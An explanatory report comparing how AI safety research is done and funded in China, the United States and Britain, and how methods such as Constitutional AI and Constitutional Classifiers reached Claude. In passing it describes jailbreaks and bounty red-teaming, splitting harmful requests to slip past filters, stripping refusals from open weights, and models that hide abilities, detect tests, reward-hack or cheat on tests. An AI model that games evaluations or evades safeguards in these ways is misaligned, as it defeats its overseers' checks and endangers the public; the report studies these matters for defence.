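# AI safety research in China, the United States and Britain: who does it and how it reaches the models

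## What counts as safety research and what counts as safety practice

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. The branch that draws the most attention concerns the most capable models, which can write software, carry out long tasks on their own and answer expert questions in biology. It aims to prevent large harms, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, or acting against the wishes of the people who run it. In the United States and Britain, many of the best-known researchers on these problems work for the companies that build the models, while in China most researchers work at universities or state-funded laboratories.

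Employers matter because research protects people only once a company changes a model or how it releases one. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) set out a research agenda to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. If they are right, the number of safety papers a country produces is a poor guide to how safe its models are.

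### Who does the work

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. American examples include OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain has Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Chinese examples include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance (which created TikTok) and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The count depends on how loosely one defines "near". Nathan Labenz, who recorded Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* after two weeks in the country in July 2026, put the number at 10 to 12 in each country using a loose definition, but added that most close watchers of the American industry would not place 12 companies at the true frontier. In-house research is safety research by a developer's own employees.

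Universities are the second kind of institution. They include Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan in China, Berkeley and Harvard in the United States, and Oxford and Cambridge in Britain. China also has state laboratories, which are research institutes that government founded or mainly funds. These include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is the most important one here. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry and contribute technical breakthroughs. Although safety is not its stated purpose, the laboratory has produced safety tests such as SALAD-Bench, a set of questions that check whether a model gives dangerous answers.

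Nonprofits do much of the American safety work. METR measures what models can do without human help, Redwood Research studies how to use a model safely when nobody can be sure of its intentions, and FAR.AI tries to break models' protections. In Britain, the London Initiative for Safe AI gives independent researchers a place to work. China has very little nonprofit work of this kind. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests models and tracks Chinese safety papers, is mentioned most often, and Cognitive Revolution found that Chinese universities do the work that nonprofits do in the United States.

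Finally, government institutes test models or coordinate those who do. Britain has the AI Security Institute and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's self-described counterpart to these institutes. The older China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs safety assessments that companies register for.

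### Frontier safety research, content security and the word *anquan*

Frontier safety research is technical work on preventing severe harm from the most capable models, whether through misuse or the models' own behaviour. Misuse includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Harmful behaviour by the models themselves includes deception and, at the extreme, loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, is similarly limited to risks that arise at the frontier of capability. It leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had included.

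Content security is a separate category: the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping prohibited content, including political content, out of a model's answers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft national standard, addresses some cybersecurity problems, but its American translators say its main concern is content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Results on tests for this content, which might include questions about Chinese history, don't show whether a model would explain how to grow a pathogen.

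The two aims can use the same tools, which is one reason not to dismiss content security. Labenz describes asking Chinese chatbots a sensitive question and watching the answer begin to appear before a refusal replaced it. The refusal came from a separate monitor that read the model's output and cut it off. Engineers could use the same sort of monitor to block weapons recipes, but the monitor's existence does not show that they have.

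Language makes all this harder to sort out. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) separates the two for English readers: safety is protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and security is protection of the systems themselves against attack. Chinese has one term for the pair, and it takes in content security too, as Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains. The draft standard's full Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, and the translators rendered it first as part of "cybersecurity" and then as "safety". China's cybersecurity standards committee chose "safety" for the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The translators of DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper”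 (Excerpts)* (2019) chose "security" for a document that brings up Asimov's laws of robotics and the ethical worries surrounding AI. Some analysts give up and write "safety/security". (English is not entirely tidy either: Britain's AI Security Institute was the AI Safety Institute until 2025.)

In Chinese AI policy and research, *anquan* can refer to content control as well as frontier safety, so counting every *anquan* evaluation as frontier safety work would credit China with far too much. Sheehan points out that China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations" meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and of content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. But treating *anquan* as a polite word for censorship would miss the research on dangerous capabilities that Chinese scientists publish. It could also miss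 shifts in policy, such as the Party's call in July 2024 for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

Some of the difficulty would remain even with better translation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals are part of what the Chinese state means by AI safety, and that key aspects of the resulting view are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An earlier Chinese standard for generative AI supports this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, found that it names more than 30 safety risks. Algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information are on the same list as answers about China's political system. The workable remedy is to sort papers by subject and ignore the label. Concordia AI did this for its collection of Chinese papers. It included work on frontier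 models that dealt with alignment, misuse, resistance to attack or the detection of dangerous abilities, and excluded work on protecting data or preventing the theft of model files. Concordia AI acknowledges that its rule also excludes many relevant papers on smaller models.

### Alignment, safeguards and open weights

Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rated higher more likely. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique and that it also made models more helpful to users. This helpfulness gave companies a commercial reason to adopt RLHF, which many safety findings lack. One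 known weakness of RLHF is that raters cannot reliably judge answers they do not understand, and such answers become more common as models improve.

A safeguard is a measure inside or around a deployed model that blocks harmful use. A company can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, or run a filter on its servers that screens requests and the model's answers.

This matters a great deal when a developer publishes open weights, a model's learned parameters, for anyone to download, run and alter. The filter does not come with the download, and further training can undo the refusals. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, unlike most leading American ones. People in China told Labenz that the newest open models are too large to run on a laptop, so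 in practice other businesses will run them, and Chinese regulation accordingly applies to the service a business offers rather than to the underlying model. Labenz thought this was a fair point about a person in a mental health crisis, but it is a much weaker one about a well-funded group with its own hardware.

Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

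### From finding to practice

Safety practice is what a developer does to a model or its release through training, safeguards, testing, disclosure or delay. Five steps separate a research finding from a change in practice.

1. Someone makes the finding.
2. Someone confirms it on a frontier model, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.
3. The developer builds it into training or into a safeguard.
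4. Someone tests the result.
5. The test affects the release: the developer adds protections, restricts access, postpones the launch or drops it.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took the last step in 2025, when releasing new models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that the fourth step has become less trustworthy, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

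The following example, including its figures, is invented to show who has to agree at each step. People who want dangerous help sometimes split a request into twenty harmless-looking messages, and a filter that checks one message at a time can miss them. A researcher discovers that the numbers a model computes internally shift in a recognisable way as the messages accumulate. On a small model, a detector that uses those numbers catches 90 of 100 split requests, while the ordinary filter catches 40.

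**If she works for a frontier developer,** her team lead must agree that the project is worth her time. For the second step, she must persuade whoever allocates computing power to give her hours on the company's newest model. Suppose the detector now catches 75 in 100 and also interrupts one innocent conversation in 200. In the third step, the engineers who run the filters and the product managers who answer for annoyed customers decide whether to use it. They could easily reject it, since one in 200 is an enormous number of people for a popular chatbot. If they accept it, the company's testing team attacks the new arrangement, perhaps with invited outside testers.

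Senior managers then decide about the release. At Google DeepMind, this stage includes safety case reviews before external launches, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A review of the company's April 2026 rules, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, still found heavy reliance on internal judgement and little accountability to anyone outside. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American public bodies with some part in frontier AI, none of which clearly owns model evaluation or release decisions. The imaginary researcher may therefore need approval from five or six people, all of whom work for the company that wants to release the product.

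**If she works at a university,** the first step is the easy one. She needs a supervisor and a grant, and she can pick a subject that would embarrass a company. The second step depends on whose model she wants. Her detector reads a model's internal numbers, which the makers of closed models do not show to customers, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give her access. With an open-weight model she needs nobody's permission, whether she is in Beijing or Boston. But she still has to pay for the computers to run it, and the Kimi K3 model that Labenz mentions has 2.8 trillion parameters.

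At the third step she has no power. An engineer at a developer has to read her paper, believe it, rebuild the detector and then persuade the same product managers. If the developer publishes its weights, the detector will protect only the developer's own service and not the copies that other people run. The company decides on the tests before launch. She can test the public service afterwards and publish what she finds, which may shape the next release but not this one. Managers she may never meet control the fifth step. In China the Cyberspace Administration of China is also involved, because it reviews AI services for its registry of approved ones, first at provincial and then at national level. The Chinese rules have mainly concerned content, so the regulator might not ask about her detector.

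A researcher outside industry has one advantage over her counterpart in a company. Even if every company turns down her work, anyone can use the published paper later. A company may keep a result to itself, and Delaney and colleagues give respectable reasons for doing so as well as commercial ones. For example, a published defence can teach attackers how to beat it.

### Two patterns, with exceptions

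As a first approximation, a single company carries out all five steps in the United States and Britain, with nonprofits and government institutes helping mostly at the fourth, while in China universities and state laboratories do the first two steps and companies do the other three. The Chinese companies have largely treated *anquan* as a matter of complying with regulation.

The exceptions are sizeable. Western universities contribute a great deal, particularly to research that doesn't require the largest models. Delaney and colleagues single out mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal numbers mean, as well suited to academics. Chinese companies publish too. Most of the 11 key Chinese safety groups that Concordia AI picked out in 2024 were in universities, but one was ByteDance's Responsible AI team. The ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work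 were in the United States, however. By autumn 2026, Wagner and Lindblad were covering more company work in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, including a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

The American pattern, too, may hold for only some of the country's developers. Labenz concedes that Chinese safeguards are weaker than American ones on average, but he attributes most of the gap to OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those two, he argues, American safeguards would be only slightly stronger than Chinese ones.

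## Who publishes the research, and why it settled there

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, and most of the groups that regularly write such papers are at universities. In the United States and Britain, company papers get the most citations, though university researchers probably write more papers. The size of each lead depends on the definition of safety research, and every count leaves out work that companies don't publish.

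### Chinese papers and research groups

Concordia AI's database goes back to April 2023 and includes papers on the safety of frontier models to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It also counts preprints, which authors post online before peer review. *The State of AI Safety in China* gives an average of 6 papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 for the six months up to spring 2024. According to ZDNet Korea, the next edition put the monthly average at 26, up from 11 a year earlier. The 11 is consistent with the older figures, which average about 10 a month over the 13 months.

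Concordia AI published the 2026 edition in July. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites two monthly counts from it, around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Comparing single months is risky because conference deadlines bunch papers together. But Cognitive Revolution found 50 to 60 papers a month in the same database by mid-2026, so April's count seems fairly typical.

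That is more than a ninefold rise in about three years. Some of it may reflect growth in Chinese AI research overall rather than a greater focus on safety. China leads the world in AI publications of all kinds, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) summarised. Safety papers as a share of all Chinese AI papers would be a better measure of priorities.

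Concordia AI also counts research groups. It looks at the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually guided the work, and lists a "key" group when one such person has appeared on at least three frontier safety papers. That rule produced 11 groups in 2024. The October 2023 list had 13, and the number fell because Concordia AI had raised the threshold, even though more Chinese groups were taking an interest. The 2026 report lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities.

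Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten, a large share for one institution. If that share held in April 2026, the laboratory co-wrote five or six of that month's 57 papers. About 70 percent of the groups are at universities, but the universities' share of papers may differ, because a group with three papers counts the same as a group with thirty.

The 2024 list has even fewer good examples of Chinese companies studying safety at home than it first appears to. The ByteDance team on it was based in the United States, and Microsoft Research Asia, also on the list, belongs to an American company.

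### American and British papers

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated between January 2022 and July 2024, on technical ways to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They counted a paper if one of the companies had put it on its website or if the first author listed one of them as an employer.

That figure isn't comparable with China's 57 a month, because it covers only three companies, two to four years earlier, while China's covers the whole country in 2026. Labenz roughly guessed that the United States and the rest of the English-speaking world produce anywhere from 50 to a few hundred papers a month. On that estimate, China's output could be anywhere from about equal to several times smaller.

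*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for comparing companies and universities. It covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers started with 9,439 papers on generative AI and searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "trust". They then used an OpenAI model to judge whether each remaining paper concerned safety or reliability.

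This left 1,178 papers, of which 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies. Many had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper. Counted this way, the universities had 438 papers and the companies 255. The universities therefore wrote between 63 and 67 percent of the papers, depending on the method.

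So by the broadest available count, companies and nonprofits do not produce most Western safety research. This is despite a sample that favors companies, since it includes most of the largest American developers but only six universities, leaving out Harvard, Princeton and every British university. Adding the missing universities would increase the academic lead, while adding nonprofits would reduce it by an unknown amount. The sample includes papers from METR or Redwood Research only if someone at one of the eleven institutions helped write them.

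Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, each received far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. In generative AI research as a whole, company papers also averaged more citations than university papers, 78 compared with 22. After adjusting for subject, a company paper had up to about a 9 percent chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent at most for a university paper.

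The true lead may be larger. Strauss and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's best-known paper on RLHF, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from their data. Their count for all of OpenAI's generative AI research was 17,709 citations, so including the paper would have raised it by almost three quarters.

Citations are an imperfect measure of safety research. Strauss and colleagues' alignment category includes work on making a model functional and helpful, so a popular paper in it may owe many of its citations to people building better chatbots. They also concede that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies then refine. Universities and companies publish surprisingly little together, but they are less separate than that suggests because researchers constantly move between them.

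### How the definition changes the answer

Strauss and colleagues' definition of safety and reliability research would cover a paper that measures whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to poor patients, one that counts how often a model invents court cases, and one that tests whether a model will hide a dangerous ability from an examiner. Only the third of these hypothetical papers would be frontier safety research.

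Nobody has published what share of the papers in their whole sample meets the narrower definition, so the shares used here are assumptions. If half of the 383 company papers qualify, that makes about 192. If a fifth of the 795 university papers also qualify, that makes 159, and the companies lead with 55 percent of the total. If a quarter of the university papers qualify instead, that makes about 199, and the universities lead by about seven papers.

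The companies publish more frontier safety papers than the universities only if their papers are a little more than twice as likely to concern the frontier. This narrow version of the claim is plausible, because company safety work concentrates on alignment and testing, while academics do nearly all the research on ethics and bias, much of which a frontier definition would exclude. But it is unproven, and if the universities outside the sample were included, the ratio would have to be higher still.

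The definition of safety research matters just as much when comparing countries. Concordia AI uses a narrower definition than Strauss and colleagues, who include research on bias and privacy. China's monthly total would be much higher under the broader definition, so anyone who compared the two studies directly would underestimate China's output.

### What the counts leave out

A company engineer might spend a year improving the filter that blocks weapons questions and publish nothing, while a doctoral student might publish three papers in the same year on variations of a single attack. A count of publications would include only the student's work, regardless of which of them made a model safer.

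Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that it can also make a model more capable, so publishing it may help a competitor. It may also help foreign governments. Some employees don't want to spend weeks writing up a result that their colleagues already use. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and add that it has also changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of the Gemini models.

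A newer attempt shows how easily a lab's publication habits can be mistaken for its priorities. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, with data running to 2025. In this sample, the share of research about safety fell markedly over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which the search hadn't covered, and Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

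Another reader objected that companies rarely publish what makes their leading models more capable, so the public record cannot show what fraction of work on those models goes to safety. Leaving out that capabilities work makes safety look like a bigger part of what companies do. The record also omits their unpublished safety work, which makes companies look less productive compared with universities.

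Even careful searches miss public papers. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because faulty code had excluded relevant company papers. Strauss and colleagues found that the publication database they used contained no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's website, but they did not do the same for Meta.

### What each group studies and neglects

Delaney and colleagues sorted their 80 company papers into eleven approaches. They put each paper under only one approach, even if it was relevant to two.

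| Approach | What it involves | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | Improving RLHF and similar training, especially where people struggle to judge an answer | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what a model's internal numbers mean | 19 |
| Robustness | Making a model behave well when it receives strange or hostile input | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | 9 |
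| Power-seeking | Finding out whether models try to gain power, and how to prevent it | 3 |
| Honesty | Getting a model to report its beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Making a model worse at particular dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms | Creating models that misbehave on purpose, to try out remedies on them | 1 |
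| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control | Limiting the harm from a model that may have the wrong aims | 0 |

Almost two thirds of the papers concern human feedback or interpretability. Delaney and colleagues explain such choices by three incentives: a company's reputation, its legal obligations and the usefulness of its product. Human feedback helps with reputation and usefulness, since it makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers and more likely to help them. Companies have weaker incentives to study multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design, and Delaney and colleagues expected all three to progress slowly unless governments, charities or academics paid for them.

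Research on AI control is the best evidence that nonprofits matter more than paper counts suggest, because even a few papers can matter if they are the first on a subject. By July 2024, academics and nonprofits were already exploring control, but the three companies had published nothing on it.

Strauss and colleagues worry about a different gap, in research on what happens after models are released. They searched for work on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers touched on them. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation, and companies had 8. Universities had 16 papers on behaviours such as flattery, persuasion and reward hacking, and companies had 6. None of the papers on these behaviours dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

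Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts catastrophes ahead of present harms. Even someone who accepts that philosophy, and so isn't troubled by a shortage of papers on copyright, should worry that only four papers in the whole database addressed moderation and filtering practices. Filters are among the main protections around a deployed model, and both companies and universities have published very little about how they work in practice. Few of the company papers studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

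Chinese researchers had different gaps. In 2024, alignment was their most popular subject and interpretability was rare, partly because Concordia AI didn't count papers on small models, which much interpretability work uses. But several Chinese groups were already publishing on multi-agent safety, while the three Western companies had no papers on it. Fudan University researchers tried to align groups of agents with social norms, and a Tsinghua group attacked multi-agent systems to test their protections.

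The differences have since narrowed. ZDNet Korea's account of the 2025 report lists interpretability, detecting deception and aligning systems more capable than people among the subjects that had become active in China. In more recent papers, Labenz found close Chinese counterparts to Western work on models that copy themselves and models that behave differently when they detect a test. In 2026, AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* highlighted new papers on agent security and interpretability.

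Labenz repeatedly asked Chinese researchers whether anyone was trying to base a model's character on Confucian or other traditional thought, and was surprised to find nobody who was. One professor said his own generation was probably the weakest on traditional philosophy in Chinese history, because they were all engineers. Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a test that checks models' answers for Chinese values such as harmony, but the test doesn't train models on a philosophical tradition.

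### Charity, foreign money and careers

Many American safety researchers work outside both companies and universities because wealthy donors fund them. Labenz says this usually starts with a few unusual people persuading one wealthy patron to support an unpopular idea for years. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Nick Corvino estimated that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. He expects them to give well over $1 billion next year, once companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have sold shares to the public. If he is right, much of the new money for independent research will presumably come from people who got rich from the companies whose models the researchers study.

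China has the wealth for something similar. Its 539 billionaires hold about $2.2 trillion, roughly a quarter of what American billionaires hold. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, while American charitable giving came to $557 billion, 27 times as much, and the difference in billionaire wealth explains only a small part of that gap.

Companies also give a much larger share of donations in China than in the United States. They supplied 77 percent of Chinese donations in 2023, and individuals supplied 22 percent. In the United States, individuals gave 67 percent and companies 7 percent. This matters for a young and unusual field because an individual can fund a strange idea on a hunch, while a company has to justify its gift to more people. Health and education took more than 60 percent of Chinese donations. Scientific research received about 10 percent, or 14.6 billion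 yuan, but EconoTimes notes that this figure doesn't show how much went to AI safety.

Charity law steers money in the same direction. China's Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Private donors can still fund work the state has approved, and Corvino argues that the system encourages them to choose causes officials already recognise as useful. AI safety may well become one of those causes, since Chinese leaders now mention it often. For now, a small group with an idea that no ministry has endorsed has few sources of funding.

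Foreign funding is more tightly restricted. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or file its temporary activities through a Chinese partner. If it uses a partner, the money must go through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts for the project. Public security authorities oversee the system. A foundation in California therefore cannot simply send a grant to four researchers in Beijing, as it could to four in London. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by Corvino, found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad to getting the same share from within China.

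Corvino concludes that independent Chinese AI safety has "basically no money". This is probably close to the truth, though the donation figures cannot confirm it. The claim has more support as an explanation of who publishes the research, because it fits the fact that researchers ended up in universities. A university already provides salaries, students and legal standing, so someone who wants to study deception in language models can do it there without founding an organization.

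AI safety careers depend on funding. Corvino, who lived in Beijing, met many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time. Apart from underfunded doctoral places and a handful of jobs, they had no way to do so, and their families and friends expected them to find a "real" job. In San Francisco, Washington or London, people with the same interest can build very well-paid careers. High pay also draws people to the companies, which can offer access to the newest models as well.

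Labenz thinks Chinese academia took up the subject faster than American academia did. But professors and doctoral students have to think about promotion, which makes it harder to spend years on an idea that colleagues consider eccentric. Tsinghua University is trying to recreate some of what Western nonprofits offer. In July 2026 its College of AI launched a safety hub whose speakers named the London Initiative for Safe AI and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, as models. They want to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing.

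Governments pay for some of the remaining work. Britain's AI Security Institute gives grants to outside researchers, and its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with about £15 million from the institute and partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. That is a useful sum for a university group, but small beside Corvino's estimate for philanthropy. In China the state mainly supports safety through institutions with much wider duties, where safety competes with their other work. The China AI Safety and Development Association links people who already work at places such as Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and it started without a budget and staff of its own.

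Some Chinese safety firms get their money from customers instead. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that help companies get onto the government's list of approved AI services, which has more than 6,000 entries. These customers want approval, so they have little reason to pay for research on dangers the regulator doesn't ask about.

### Computing power, model access and open weights

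Training a frontier model costs at least tens of millions of dollars in computing, which almost no university in any country can afford. Most safety experiments cost far less because they start from a model someone else has trained. But testing whether a different training method would have prevented a fault may require repeating much of the training.

Chinese cities subsidise computing mainly for businesses, which does little directly for professors. Lawfare reports that Shenzhen gave about 40 firms nearly 200 million yuan in its first batch of computing vouchers, in March 2025. A development zone in Beijing reimburses firms for 30 percent of their spending on computing services, up to 20 million yuan each.

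Access to models separates insiders from outsiders more sharply than money does. A developer's employees can study a model months before its release and see how people use it afterwards. Strauss and colleagues list what companies have that outsiders lack: records of conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used in later training, and the results of internal tests. Companies that give academics access usually limit what the academics can see and want to approve any publication. Better access is probably the strongest reason for an ambitious Western researcher to join a company, and it would remain a reason even if universities paid the same.

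Open weights remove part of the barrier. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer watching, read its internal numbers at each step and change them to see what happens. They can also train it further, or remove its refusals and measure what it can do without them. Their copy stays the same for as long as they keep it, whereas a company can change the model behind its website overnight, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

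Western researchers use Chinese models in this way too. As Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, reported, a team that included people from Berkeley and Google DeepMind studied Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to learn how to detect a model that is hiding something. Earlier experiments had used models that researchers trained to lie. The Chinese models already withheld information on censored political subjects, so the team could try to extract facts that the models had learned but would not tell. Content security had accidentally produced good test material for frontier safety research. (The resemblance has limits, since a model that keeps quiet about politics because its developer wanted it to is not plotting against its developer.)

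A researcher who downloads a model's weights may be able to prove that the model has stored a fact it refuses to state, but the weights alone won't show which stage of training caused the refusal. It could come from the initial training text, the human ratings or a later round of corrections. To separate these causes, the researcher would need the training data, copies of the model from different stages and a record of the scores it received. Developers that publish a finished model usually keep most of that private.

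The same gap appears with faults that matter more for safety. Suppose a university group discovers that an open model cheats on programming tests. The group can measure how often it happens, look for an internal sign of it and try to train the habit away, but it cannot watch the habit form or stop the original training when cheating began to earn reward. Only the developer could have done that, because the group gets the weights only once they are public.

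Open weights let Chinese academics work on models this capable without jobs at the companies. They don't explain why China in particular relies on universities, since anyone in the world can download them. Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains its own models, called InternLM, so its safety researchers can in principle follow a model from the first day of training, as employees of Anthropic or OpenAI can.

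## How research reaches the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Researchers inside a frontier developer can take a safety method from experiment to released model within months, and they sometimes publish the paper after the model is released. Methods from universities have tended to take a year or two. But the faster route depends on managers, who can also deny a research team resources or rewrite the rule that required the company to act on its findings.

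### Constitutional AI

In ordinary RLHF, people compare a model's answers, including its answers to harmful requests. Anthropic wanted to replace most of that work with a written list of principles, and described its method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022).

The first stage starts from a model that Anthropic has trained only to be helpful, so it will answer almost anything. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the model explains how. Anthropic then prompts the model to criticise its answer against a principle, such as not helping people invade someone's privacy, and prompts it again to rewrite the answer without the fault. Anthropic collects many such rewritten answers and trains the model on them, so that it gives the better answer first time.

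In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request, and an AI model picks the one that better fits the principles. Anthropic uses those choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. RLHF does the same with human choices. People still wrote the principles and supplied the ratings used to train the preference model on helpfulness. Anthropic reported that the finished model explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

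Claude went on general release on 14 March 2023, three months after the paper, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023). Anthropic says it first used the method on Claude models in 2023 but doesn't say which version came first, so the wait between paper and release was at least three months. Commercial appeal probably helped the method's adoption, because AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback and a chatbot that explains its refusals is less annoying than one that changes the subject.

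The method is also still in use. Anthropic published Claude's first constitution in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), and replaced it on 21 January 2026. Fortune (2026) described the old one as a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The new one gives reasons, because Anthropic now thinks a model that knows the reasons will cope better with situations that no rule covers. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers for later versions. Anthropic admits that its models may still behave differently from what the document describes.

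### Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. The most worrying kind is universal, meaning that one strategy works on nearly every question in a field. Someone without expertise would need a universal jailbreak to get through the many steps of making a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained against such attacks. The training used a different sort of constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.

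A model without safety training writes harmful and harmless questions and answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two classifiers on the collection. One classifier checks the user's request, while the other checks the answer as it appears and estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops mid-sentence.

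Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours over two months. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Under the strictest marking, which required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, nobody got answers to more than six. But the prototype refused too many innocent requests and cost too much to run.

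The next version of the classifiers was more practical. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude from 86 percent without classifiers to 4.4 percent. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7 percent more computation. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260, though an increase that small could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

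In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude protected by filters online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The filters held for five days. Over the last two days, four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight questions, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could not do.

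Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4's new protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025), less than four months after Sharma and colleagues' paper. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explains much of the speed. In it, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Sharma and colleagues did their research as part of that commitment. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it switched them on as a precaution.

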